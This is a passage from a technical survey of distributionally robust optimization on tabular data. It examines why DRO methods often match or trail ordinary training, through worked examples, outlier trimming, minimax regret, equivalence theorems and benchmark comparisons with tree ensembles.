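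The coin-toss solution also arises outside this example. Let e be the lowest error rate any classifier could reach using the recorded features. For each combination of features, the opponent can keep equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, and these people make up a share 2e of the population. Under log loss, predicting 0.5 for everyone is therefore optimal for CVaR whenever α is at most 2e. If the best possible error rate on the Californian income task is close to XGBoost's 18.3%, this holds for every α up to about 0.36. A network trained for a limited time on a finite table won't reach this solution exactly, but its predictions should move towards 0.5.

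A smaller set avoids the coin toss but may not help. At α = 0.8 the opponent can raise weights by at most a quarter, and DRO predicts about 0.67 for group A and 0.60 for group B. It adjusts only group A's prediction, because the highest single loss is there. If the real change is instead that group B's rate falls to 0.5, which this set allows, ERM still has the lower loss, 0.607 against 0.629. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) makes the related point that a poorly aligned set can need a large radius and so lead to overly conservative decisions.

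### Worst-case distributions and real states

Whether this happens on real tables depends on what the worst-case distributions look like. In his talk on the later WhyShift work, Namkoong took a DRO model trained on California and compared its accuracy on its own worst-case distribution with the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on each state. He concluded that the worst-case distribution "does not match real targets", and added that even the accuracy in California is low. In *Week 2*, he makes the same complaint about income prediction, under the heading "over-pessimism of the worst-case".

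Low accuracy on the worst case is not in itself a fault, because if the set contains the real states, the worst-case loss must be at least as high as the loss in any of them. The comparison is also uneven, since each state has its own locally trained model while the worst-case figure comes from a Californian one. Scoring the Californian model on every state would show more clearly how much worse the set's worst member is than the worst real state. The low accuracy in California is stronger evidence of a fault, because one would expect it from a model whose predictions have moved towards 0.5.

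Namkoong and his co-authors also tested whether the worst-case distribution is at least good to train on. They trained LightGBM and XGBoost on the distribution found by DRO with a KL set. These trees differ from ordinary ones only in their training distribution, so the weakness of neural networks on tables can't explain the result. On the public insurance task, the worst result across 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy on the targets dropped a lot.

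This is not quite DRO for trees, because the opponent does not adjust the weights in response to the trees. But the experiment does show a trade-off on real data, since the KL weights improved results for the state where ordinary training did worst and worsened them for most other states.

### Why the highest losses are often noise

Under log loss, the opponent puts extra weight on rows where the model gave a low probability to what happened. This is useful when the model is wrong about a whole kind of person. But even a model that predicts the true rates has high losses wherever an unlikely outcome occurs. In the two-group example, ERM predicts the true rates, yet the highest loss falls on the members of group A without the outcome. Nothing in the table distinguishes them from the rest of their group, so a model can lower their loss only by raising the loss of the people with the same features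 who did have the outcome.

Recording errors are concentrated in the rows with the highest losses. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 95% chance of the outcome, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The table then misreports 19 of the 950 people who had the outcome and one of the 50 who didn't. It lists 68 people without the outcome, and 19 of them, or 28%, are errors. A model that correctly predicts a 95% chance for everyone has its highest losses on these 68 rows. CVaR at α = 0.05 would put all its weight on them, so errors that make up 2% of the table would get over a quarter of the weight.

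### DORO and the COMPAS experiment

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, blame such rows for much of DRO's poor record. When they applied DRO to subgroup tasks, its accuracy was often below that of ERM and jumped up and down during training. They suggest removing the rows with the very highest losses before the opponent moves. Formally, they assume that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution, and minimise

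$$\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}(P')}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)] \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{P}_n = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon \tilde{P} \text{ for some } \tilde{P}.$$

The set 𝒫(P′) is an ordinary chi-squared or CVaR set, but centred on P′, the part of the data on which the current model has the lowest loss. In each batch, the algorithm drops the fraction ε of rows with the highest loss, computes the usual DRO loss on the rest, and takes a gradient step.

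On the four rows from the first section, with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, setting ε = 0.25 drops the last row. CVaR at α = 0.5 then averages over the worst one and a half of the remaining three rows, which gives (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5, or 0.33. Plain CVaR was 0.85 and the ERM average was 0.5, so dropping one row changes the objective from more pessimistic than ERM to more optimistic.

Zhai and colleagues tested their diagnosis on COMPAS, a table for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training rows. They trained a small network by ERM, deleted the 200 rows with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh network each time until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 rows, CVaR and chi-squared DRO became stable and did well. The researchers then flipped a random 20% of the remaining labels. ERM got slightly worse, while both forms of DRO lost a lot of accuracy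 and became unstable again.

The flipped labels are good evidence that label noise hurts DRO more than ERM, though 20% is a lot of noise. The deletions are harder to interpret. They removed a fifth of the table, on a task where the best models are wrong about 31% of the time. Most of the deleted rows were probably accurate records, perhaps of people who reoffended when they were unlikely to, or didn't when they were likely to. Zhai and colleagues identify outliers by their high loss, and DRO gives more weight to high-loss rows, so deleting them was bound to make DRO's task easier.

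The coin-toss solution could also explain these results, without requiring the original table to contain bad data. At an error rate near 31%, predicting 0.5 for everyone is optimal for CVaR at any α up to about 0.6. Predictions would then cluster around 0.5, where a tiny change in the network flips many of them at once. Accuracy would fluctuate while the loss fell smoothly, as Zhai and colleagues observed, and the losses they plot are near 0.693. Deleting unpredictable rows lowers the achievable error rate and moves DRO away from the coin-toss solution, while flipping a fifth of the labels moves it back.

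The final results on COMPAS are close. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals between ±0.05 and ±0.6 points. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among four overlapping groups (white, other, male and female).

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 | 69.1 |
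| Chi-squared | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 69.6 | 69.2 |

In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, trimming raised the worst-group accuracy of chi-squared DRO by 1.9 points and that of CVaR by 0.9, but the trimmed methods beat ERM by at most 0.4 points. They used a single random split that left about 2,160 rows for validation and testing, so 0.4 points corresponds to fewer than ten people. The intervals reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of those rows. ERM's worst-group accuracy was only half a point below its average, so there was little to correct. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and they call choosing a model without such labels a very hard problem.

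Outliers don't seem to be the main reason for DRO's weak results. If they were, trimmed DRO should have done well in later benchmarks, but trimmed versions of CVaR and chi-squared DRO had no consistent advantage in either WhyShift or Gardner's subgroup tests.

Trimming also has a theoretical limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that, without further information, no method can reliably distinguish outliers from genuine hard cases. The same table could come from a clean population in which a few people have very high losses, or from an easy population plus some bad records, and a model that suits one is wrong for the other. In the two-group example, trimming the 10% of rows with the highest loss under ERM's predictions would remove all the members of group A without the outcome. The model would then learn to predict the outcome with certainty for everyone in the group, although one person in five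 does not have it. Huang, Lei and Shi, in *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), also warn that robust methods may mistake unusual but valid examples for harmful ones.

Another experiment by Zhai and colleagues is more directly relevant to pessimism, though it uses photographs of faces. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the training data, so a set guaranteed to cover it needs α = 0.008. Worst-group accuracy was highest at values of α many times larger, around 0.25 for the trimmed methods. Guarding against every subpopulation as small as the smallest group was worse for that group than guarding only against much larger ones.

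### Contamination in the training data and in the target

Two studies from 2026 return to outliers, one in the training data and the other in the target. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends trimming to survival models, which predict how long patients live. The usual loss compares each patient with everyone still alive at the time, so it doesn't split into one term per row and DORO's sorting rule doesn't apply. The paper's algorithm instead uses gradient steps to learn two sets of weights, one that reduces the influence of suspected outliers and one that emphasises the hardest of the remaining patients.

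They tested it on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, and FLC, a study of blood proteins and survival in the general population. To create outliers, they took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and gave them new survival times that contradicted the prediction. The scores below are C-indices for linear models. A C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, and guessing scores 0.5.

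| Method | METABRIC, overall | METABRIC, worst group | FLC, overall | FLC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox model | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.793 | 0.618 |
| Outlier-resistant Cox model | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.626 |
| Trimming with DRO | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.798 | 0.631 |

On METABRIC the combined method did best, and an outlier-resistant model with no worst-case objective achieved over half of the combined method's gain for the worst group. But untrimmed DRO also beat the ordinary model even with the outliers left in, the reverse of the COMPAS result. This depended on the implementation, since another version of chi-squared DRO, which did not split the sample, scored only 0.459 for the worst group. On FLC the differences were well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of nearly 0.04).

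On FLC, the trimmed DRO model ranked patients as well as the ordinary one, but its survival probabilities were worse. The C-index misses this difference because it measures only ranking. The integrated Brier score, an average squared error for the probabilities, was 0.119 for the DRO model and 0.100 for the ordinary one. This fits the two-group example, where limiting the worst case made DRO's probabilities less accurate. The difference matters if a doctor wants to tell a patient the chance of surviving five years, but it matters less for deciding whom to examine first.

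Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, consider contamination in the target instead. The training data are clean, but a fraction ε of the cases met in use may be almost anything. They contrast this with CVaR by asking which distribution is a part of the other. CVaR assumes that the target is a part of the source, so the opponent deletes easy rows. In their set the source is a part of the target, so the opponent adds hard ones:

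$$Q=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon R \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{worst-case loss}=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\epsilon\,\max_z \ell(z).$$

Most of this objective is the ordinary average, and ε sets the weight of the worst case. The maximum over all possible records z can be infinite, because a house, for example, could have any price. Chen and colleagues therefore use the data to learn a region that contains nearly all of it, let the opponent add records only inside that region, and bound the contribution of everything outside separately.

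In their tabular test, they used linear models to predict Californian house prices. They trained the models on the eastern half of the data and tested them on the western fifth, leaving out the band in between. Errors are in units of 10,000 dollars.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Average error over the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.7 | 27.7 |
| CVaR | 13.0 | 27.2 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 12.3 | 26.5 |
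| Contamination set | 10.7 | 23.9 |

As the charge of pessimism would predict, CVaR had a slightly higher average error than ERM and a slightly lower error on the worst cases. The contamination set did better on both measures. The form of the set may not explain this, because Chen and colleagues also replaced the empirical distribution at its centre with a smooth model fitted to the data. Running ERM on samples from that model would separate the two effects. They repeated the test with different gaps between east and west, but only on one dataset, with one direction of shift and no tree ensembles.

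### Minimax regret

Another response is to keep the set and change what the opponent maximises. A distribution can have a high loss because the model is bad for it or because its outcomes are hard to predict, and DRO treats the two alike. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract the part that no model could avoid:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}.$$

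The quantity in braces is the regret on Q. It is close to the relative regret that Liu and colleagues computed for single targets in WhyShift, but is a difference rather than a ratio.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the change with two distributions of a single number. Under the first, the number is always 0.1, and under the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

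| Prediction | Loss, first | Loss, second | Regret, first | Regret, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because its worst loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. This choice lowers the loss on the second distribution by 0.03 but makes the error on the first much larger. Chance accounts for 0.25 of the loss on the second distribution. Minimax regret chooses 0.3 because its worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

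They also give an example in which DRO seems to choose better than minimax regret. The first model has a loss of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another. The second has a loss of slightly over 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second, and the third has losses of 0 and 1. Because the third model has no loss on the first distribution, the other two each have a regret of about 0.5 there. Minimax regret selects the first model because its regret there is very slightly lower, even though its loss on the second distribution is more than twice the second model's. DRO selects the second model.

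In the two-group example at the start, worst-case regret reverses DRO's ranking of the two models. The coin-toss model's worst regret over the CVaR set is 0.693, on a distribution where everybody has the outcome and a model that knew this would have no loss. The ERM model's worst regret is lower, at 0.500, but it occurs on a distribution where everyone in group A has the outcome and nobody in group B does, which is about as implausible as ERM's worst case under DRO. With a set this broad, using regret moves the worst case from the least predictable distributions to perfectly predictable ones.

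Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with enough data, the worst regret of the trained model approaches the lowest that any model in its class can achieve. The error in this bound shrinks like B/√n, where B is the largest multiplier that the set allows on any row. The lowest achievable regret may still be large. For the Californian and Puerto Rican managers in the previous section, predicting a high income for everyone gives a regret of 20 percentage points of error in Puerto Rico, and predicting a low income for everyone gives a regret of 40 points in California. The computation also grows with the number of distributions in the set and with the square of the number of rows, so the method is easier to apply to a short list of plausible targets than to every distribution within some distance of the source.

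### Is average performance the wrong yardstick?

Much of this criticism concerns the average performance that DRO gives up, and its defenders can reply that average performance was never the goal. Namkoong describes the aim as "Do well almost all the time, instead of on average!" Zhai and colleagues relate it to the philosopher John Rawls's notion of fairness, which judges an arrangement by its worst-off members. *Week 2* describes a sepsis warning system that Epic, a health-records company, developed on data from three health systems and that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of sepsis patients, and good results at other hospitals would not help those patients.

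In the two-group example, the reply defends DRO as a form of insurance. DRO's loss is 0.106 higher than ERM's if nothing changes and 0.200 lower in ERM's worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, someone minimising expected loss would choose DRO only if the worst case had a probability above about 35%. A hospital regulator might reasonably choose it at a lower probability. But DRO works as insurance only if it reduces loss in the bad cases that actually occur, which involve real states and real groups of patients.

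Namkoong's worst-state results are the closest test of this reply on tabular data, and they support it on one of two tasks. For public insurance, the KL set improved the result in the worst state, both with DRO itself and with trees trained on its worst-case distribution. Someone who cared only about that state would be right to use it, whatever happened to the average. For income, DRO gave no reliable improvement even in the worst state, so nothing made up for the loss elsewhere. The reply has less support within a single population. In the TabPFN experiment on subgroups, larger chi-squared sets lowered the worst group's accuracy, which is the measure DRO's defenders themselves use.

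Pessimism does not fully explain DRO's weak results. A modeller can always reduce the radius, and WhyShift and TableShift both choose configurations by source accuracy, which should have ruled out any model close to chance. DRO still trailed on four of the seven pairs in WhyShift. Either the 200 trials missed the small radii, or DRO trailed for reasons that have little to do with how bad its worst case was.

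## The view that robust and ordinary training often reach the same model

Excessive pessimism could explain why DRO sometimes does worse than ordinary training, but the two often perform equally well. Several theoretical results predict this for certain losses, models and radii, where the model with the lowest worst-case loss is the same as, or very close to, the model with the lowest average loss.

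### When the loss only counts errors

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one (the 0–1 loss). All wrong rows then have the same loss, so the opponent gains nothing by favouring one wrong row over another. It can only shift weight from the right rows to the wrong ones. CVaR at level α lets it multiply the weight of the wrong rows by up to 1/α, until they fill the whole distribution. For a model with error rate e, this gives

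$$\text{worst-case error}=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

For a chi-squared set of radius r, the same reasoning gives e + √(2r·e(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 1.

| Error rate on the source | Chi-squared, r = 0.1125 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 31.9% | 30% | 75% |
| 18% | 36.2% | 36% | 90% |
| 25% | 45.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 51.7% | 60% | 100% |

In every column, the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error or stays level, so the model with the fewest errors has the lowest worst-case error, possibly tied with others. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergence sets in general. They show that the opponent can reach the worst case by giving one weight to all the rows the model misclassifies and another to all the rows it classifies correctly, so the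 worst case depends on the model only through its error rate. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a short proof for CVaR.

The result holds for any radius and any class of models, including models that fit the data badly. But it gives very little information when the set is large. At α = 0.1, every model that errs on more than 10% of Californians has a worst-case error of 100%. If every available model errs that often, they are all DRO optima, including the ERM classifier.

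Hu and colleagues point out that tuning by worst-case error on validation data selects the same settings as tuning by ordinary accuracy, apart from ties. In WhyShift, computing worst-case error on Californian records would therefore not have helped to find a better radius for Puerto Rico.

### Log loss and other training losses

Training algorithms minimise a substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as log loss, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. DRO and ERM did differ under log loss in the two-group example, but that leaves open whether they predict the same outcomes.

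Hu and colleagues prove that robust and ordinary training can give the same classifier in an ideal case. The model must be able to represent any function, the source distribution must be known exactly, and the function f that defines the divergence must be differentiable. The loss must treat the outcomes symmetrically and be "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising it with an unrestricted model gives the classifier with the fewest errors. Log loss meets both requirements. Under these conditions, DRO has a solution that predicts the same outcomes as the best possible classifier for the source. With a KL set, every solution does, because the KL opponent never reduces a row's weight to zero.

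For KL and log loss, one can work out the solution. The opponent weights each row in proportion to exp(loss/γ), where γ gets smaller as the radius grows. At the optimum, the predicted rate for each kind of person must equal the rate in the reweighted data, which gives

$$\text{predicted odds} = (\text{true odds})^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}.$$

In the two-group population, γ = 1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.027, and the predicted odds are the square roots of the true odds. Group A's odds fall from 4 to 2, so its predicted probability falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Group B's predicted probability falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Both probabilities are still above 0.5, and group A is still ranked above group B, so accuracy and AUC are exactly the same as for ERM. DRO has made every probability less accurate, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this.

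This theorem does not cover CVaR, whose f jumps to infinity at the cap on the weights and so is not differentiable there. Training with CVaR can produce the coin-toss solution, which favours neither outcome.

For a finite table and a limited model, the result is weaker. The opponent's weight for a row depends only on the row's loss and never falls as the loss rises. Given this, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original slope multiplied by the opponent's weight. If the original loss is log loss and the set is a KL set, the steeper loss is also classification-calibrated. For other sets, calibration requires that rows on which the model is undecided keep some weight.

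So DRO still optimises for the best classifier on the source, but with a steeper loss. If the model is misspecified, as a linear model usually is, the two losses can lead to different classifiers. The steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues think this does more harm than good in classification. In regression, where the same loss often serves for training and testing, they accept that DRO may lower the worst-case loss, though it is just as sensitive to outliers.

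### Limiting the opponent to groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the equivalence partly to the opponent's ability to weight every row separately. In their proposal, the user divides the training rows into categories, for example by outcome or by the time and place of collection, and the opponent can change only the proportions of the categories. This resembles group DRO, except that a divergence limits how far the proportions can move.

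The equivalence then fails even for the 0–1 loss, because worst-case error depends on which rows a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of one category and 30% of another, and a second errs on 22% of both. If the categories are the same size, the first has the lower error rate, 20% against 22%. But if the opponent may change the proportions within a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the first classifier's worst-case error is 27%, while the second's stays at 22%.

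Hu and colleagues tested the idea by training linear models with log loss on eight datasets. They used KL sets of radius 0.5 and 50 random splits into training and test data. The table shows percentage error rates for five of the eight. "Grouped DRO" uses the outcomes as categories. The last three columns give the error under the worst change in the outcomes' proportions within the same radius.

| Dataset | ERM | KL DRO | Grouped DRO | ERM, worst mix | KL DRO, worst mix | Grouped DRO, worst mix |
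|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

On Adult, ordinary KL DRO is almost indistinguishable from ERM, as the theory suggests, but on Satimage it makes 5.6 points more errors, so the two classifiers clearly differ. Grouped DRO does much better than ERM on the worst mix for Adult, Blood and Letter, but makes more errors overall. On Satimage it has no advantage over ERM even on the worst mix, though it does when the categories are subdivisions of the outcomes (50.5% against 62.1%). These tests favour grouped DRO because they use exactly the kind and size of shift that it trains for. Its gains also come from the same rebalancing of outcomes that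 complicated the subgroup results, since the categories here are the outcomes themselves.

### Models that fit every training row

A network with enough parameters can fit all its training rows. Once the loss on every row is zero, it is also zero under every reweighting of the table, so the opponent cannot raise it. This alone does not show that DRO and ERM must reach the same model, since many different models can fit the same rows.

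Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that robust and ordinary training reach the same model in some cases. Their theory covers any algorithm that assigns weights to the training rows at each iteration and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes group DRO and the usual implementations of f-divergence DRO.

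The main idea is visible in a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training rows. One row has features (1, 1, 0) and target 2, and the other has features (0, 0, 1) and target 3. Under squared loss, each gradient step adds multiples of the two feature vectors to the parameters. The parameters therefore always have the form (a, a, b), and the only values of this form that fit both rows are (1, 1, 3). Other values, such as (2, 0, 3), fit equally well, but training cannot reach them. The weights on the rows affect only how quickly training fits each one.

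The general theorem for linear models requires the rows' feature vectors to be linearly independent, which is possible only with at least as many parameters as rows. It also requires the training error to go to zero. Zhai and colleagues show that this happens if the learning rate is small enough and the row weights settle at positive values. CVaR may not meet the condition on row weights, because it gives the easiest rows no weight. In a demonstration with six images of digits and a 784-parameter linear model, ERM, training with fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

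Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide fully connected networks trained with squared loss, where the difference between the DRO and ERM predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. With log loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the same classifier however the training examples are weighted. Penalising the size of the parameters changes little unless it noticeably worsens the fit. With squared loss, if the training error still falls below ε, the predictions stay within a constant multiple of √ε of those of unpenalised ERM.

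Few of the benchmark tables meet these assumptions. In a census table with nine features, some people will have the same features but different incomes, and no model can fit them all. Even good models err on 18% of the Californians and 31% of the COMPAS defendants. The theory also assumes that training continues indefinitely, while tuned networks usually stop early. Zhai and colleagues reply that earlier benchmarks on real applications found no significant gain from robust methods even with early stopping, but that finding is empirical and does not follow from their theorems. In the TabPFN study, group DRO with true group labels raised an MLP's worst-group accuracy by 27 points, which would be hard to explain if reweighting had no effect.

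The theorems do not cover tree ensembles. A single tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome has no training errors, so there is again nothing to reweight. But the weights affect how the tree splits, so two trees that fit the same rows can still give different predictions for new people. Tuned boosted trees also normally stop well before they fit every row. In the WhyShift experiment with KL weights, the reweighted trees differed from ordinary ones, since their overall accuracy on the targets dropped a lot.

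If the weights have no effect, the final classifier depends on the training rows and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues recommend more data or pretraining. They also suggest requiring larger margins for smaller groups, or using a loss that decays more slowly on well-classified rows, since the weights do affect the final classifier under such a loss. In the TabPFN study, however, pretraining alone gave only a small gain for the worst group.

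### Small sets as regularisation

When the set is small, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a penalty. For a chi-squared set of radius r, Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(\ell)},$$

provided that the opponent does not need negative weights to reach this value. The second term penalises models whose losses vary a lot between rows. The four rows from the first section have an average loss of 0.5 and a variance of 0.225. At r = 0.1125 the formula gives 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, the figure in that section's table. It remains exact up to r ≈ 0.70, where the weight of the easiest row reaches zero.

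The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a similar result for other divergences, which holds approximately when r is small. For the KL set in the same table, the approximation is 0.75 and the true value is 0.76. CVaR has no such approximation because it does not penalise small changes in the weights.

The worst-case error depends heavily on the radius. The radius meant for sampling error is a constant divided by the number of rows, which is 0.00015 for a constant of 3 and 20,000 rows. At that radius, a model with an 18.3% error rate has a worst-case error of only 19.0%. Guaranteeing coverage of every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population takes a radius of 4.5, which is 30,000 times as large. The variance approximation does not hold at this larger radius, where it gives an impossible error rate of 134%.

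For Wasserstein sets and linear models, the penalty falls on the coefficients. Suppose a logistic regression has a coefficient of 0.5 on years of schooling. Changing a person's schooling by one year changes the log-odds by 0.5 and the log loss by at most 0.5. If the opponent can change features without limit on their range but not outcomes, and the set uses the Wasserstein distance from the first section, the worst-case loss is

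$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell]+r\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

The norm depends on how the modeller measures distance between records. If distance is the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is r times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in the lasso. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) likewise describes the radius as the size of the penalty.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) establishes exact equivalences of this kind for linear models with many common losses. For smooth nonlinear models, it finds that robust training is approximately equivalent to penalising how quickly the loss changes with the data. Tree ensembles are not smooth, because their predictions jump when a feature crosses a threshold. Even for linear models, *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022)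 shows that with higher-order Wasserstein distances, which penalise long moves more heavily, robust training is equivalent to a simple norm penalty only for linear and absolute-value losses.

Practitioners routinely tune the penalty on coefficient size in logistic regression, weight decay in networks and several penalties in XGBoost, so a well-tuned baseline is usually regularised already. DRO with a small radius adds another way to limit overfitting, and it would be surprising if this gained much. The penalties are not identical, however, because an ordinary baseline does not directly penalise the variance of its losses. Duchi and Namkoong report that their version improved on ERM in several classification problems, mainly by raising accuracy on rare classes while slightly lowering it on common ones. Those results support DRO as a regulariser but provide little evidence about how it performs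 on data from another place.

### Randomised classifiers

The 0–1 equivalence assumes that a classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same row. "Boosted CVaR Classification", by Zhai and colleagues, drops this assumption. A deterministic model with 90% accuracy has a CVaR error of 100% at α = 0.1, because its errors fill the worst tenth of rows. If five models each have 90% accuracy and no two err on the same row, picking one at random for each prediction gives every row at most a 20% chance of error. The CVaR error is then 20%, while the average error is still 10%.

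Their algorithm trains the models one after another, increasing the weight of rows that earlier models got wrong. It then chooses the probability of using each model so as to minimise the CVaR error on validation data. On COMPAS and three image datasets, it had a much lower CVaR error than ERM when α was small. However, because the COMPAS table is so small, its training data were also used as the validation data.

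The five-model example makes randomising look better than it is, because a majority vote of the same five models is deterministic and would be right on every row. The example also depends on Zhai and colleagues' assumption that each combination of features has only one correct outcome. Census records do not satisfy this assumption, and without it a low CVaR error can be worthless. Tossing a fair coin for everybody has a CVaR error of 50% at any α, which is lower than the Californian XGBoost model's 91.5% at α = 0.2, although that model is wrong on only 18.3% of rows.

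Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that the method improves tail performance by lowering accuracy for the majority, and that people could exploit its randomness. Someone refused a credit card could keep applying until the method randomly picked a model that approved the application.

### Which benchmark results these arguments explain

The equivalences can help explain why DRO tied with other methods on some WhyShift pairs and had no consistent advantage in TableShift. Both benchmarks score accuracy, and their selection rule already favours DRO models close to ERM. In the TabPFN experiment, the smallest chi-squared radius made almost no difference on the five tables, though it did some harm on the state data.

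But two models can have equal accuracy in the source and still differ. For example, two classifiers can each err on 18% of Californians, but on different people, and have very different error rates in Puerto Rico. The 0–1 theorem treats them as equally good, so it cannot predict a tie in Puerto Rico. Comparing the DRO and ERM models' predictions row by row would show whether the ties come from similar models or from different models with similar scores.

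An equivalence also cannot explain results worse than ERM's, because two methods that reach the same model must get the same score. DRO did worse than ERM on several WhyShift pairs and in mean group accuracy, so those results need another explanation. Hu and colleagues suspect that their own poor results, such as those on Satimage, come from the steeper loss and its sensitivity to outliers.

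## The view that model type and tuning matter more than the ambiguity set

Many of DRO's poor results come from comparisons with a different type of model. In WhyShift and TableShift, every DRO method trained an MLP, whereas the best competitors were usually tree ensembles. Researchers developed most DRO methods for linear models and neural networks, where a gradient step on a reweighted loss is simple to compute. Comparing such a method with XGBoost changes both the objective and the model, so the difference in accuracy A has two parts:

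$$A_{\text{XGBoost}}-A_{\text{DRO, MLP}}=\underbrace{A_{\text{XGBoost}}-A_{\text{ERM, MLP}}}_{\text{model type}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{ERM, MLP}}-A_{\text{DRO, MLP}}}_{\text{objective}}.$$

The TabPFN study by Kim and colleagues included an ERM network, so one can split its results this way. The table shows this split for the average over the three transfers between states, in percentage points.

| DRO method (on an MLP) | Mean group: behind XGBoost | Model type | Objective | Worst group: behind XGBoost | Model type | Objective |
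|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chi-squared | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| KL | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Model type accounts for about half of the deficit on the worst group, but less than a third of the deficit in mean group accuracy. Differences in tuning may also contribute, so the rest cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

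Namkoong and his co-authors point out this confound and also argue that the type of model and its tuning affect performance on the target more than the ambiguity set does. In his talk, Namkoong complains that researchers have chosen ambiguity sets mainly for mathematical convenience and have given little thought to the model class.

### A regression over 10,000 DRO models

The main evidence is an analysis of about 10,000 DRO models that differ in several respects at once. The models are trees, linear models or MLPs. They use different distances and radii, and the researchers selected them by either average or worst-case performance on validation data. The analysis also includes the share of each performance drop that comes from Y|X-shift. In outline, a regression of this kind has the form

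$$\text{target performance}=\text{task and state}+\text{model class}+\text{distance}+\text{radius}+\text{Y|X share}+\text{validation rule}+\text{error}.$$

The task and state terms give each task and state its own baseline, so a method does not look better just because it was tested on easier states. Because the trees here are also trained with DRO, the regression can separate the effect of the model type from the effect of the ambiguity set.

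Model class matters most for performance in a single target state, an ordering Namkoong summarises as "Trees >>> ambiguity set". The effect of the ambiguity set differs between predicting income and predicting public health insurance, so a set that suits one task may not suit the other. In the August 2025 revision of the WhyShift study, Liu and colleagues likewise rank model class and the selection of hyperparameters (settings such as the radius or tree depth) above the set or its radius.

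The choice of set can matter even when its average effect is small. If a larger radius gained two points on one task and lost two on the other, its average effect would be zero, but a modeller who knew this could use the larger radius only on the first task and gain two points there. A single linear term for the radius would also miss a set that works best at some middle size. The result is still evidence against the idea that one distance, or one size of set, would be a good default for census data.

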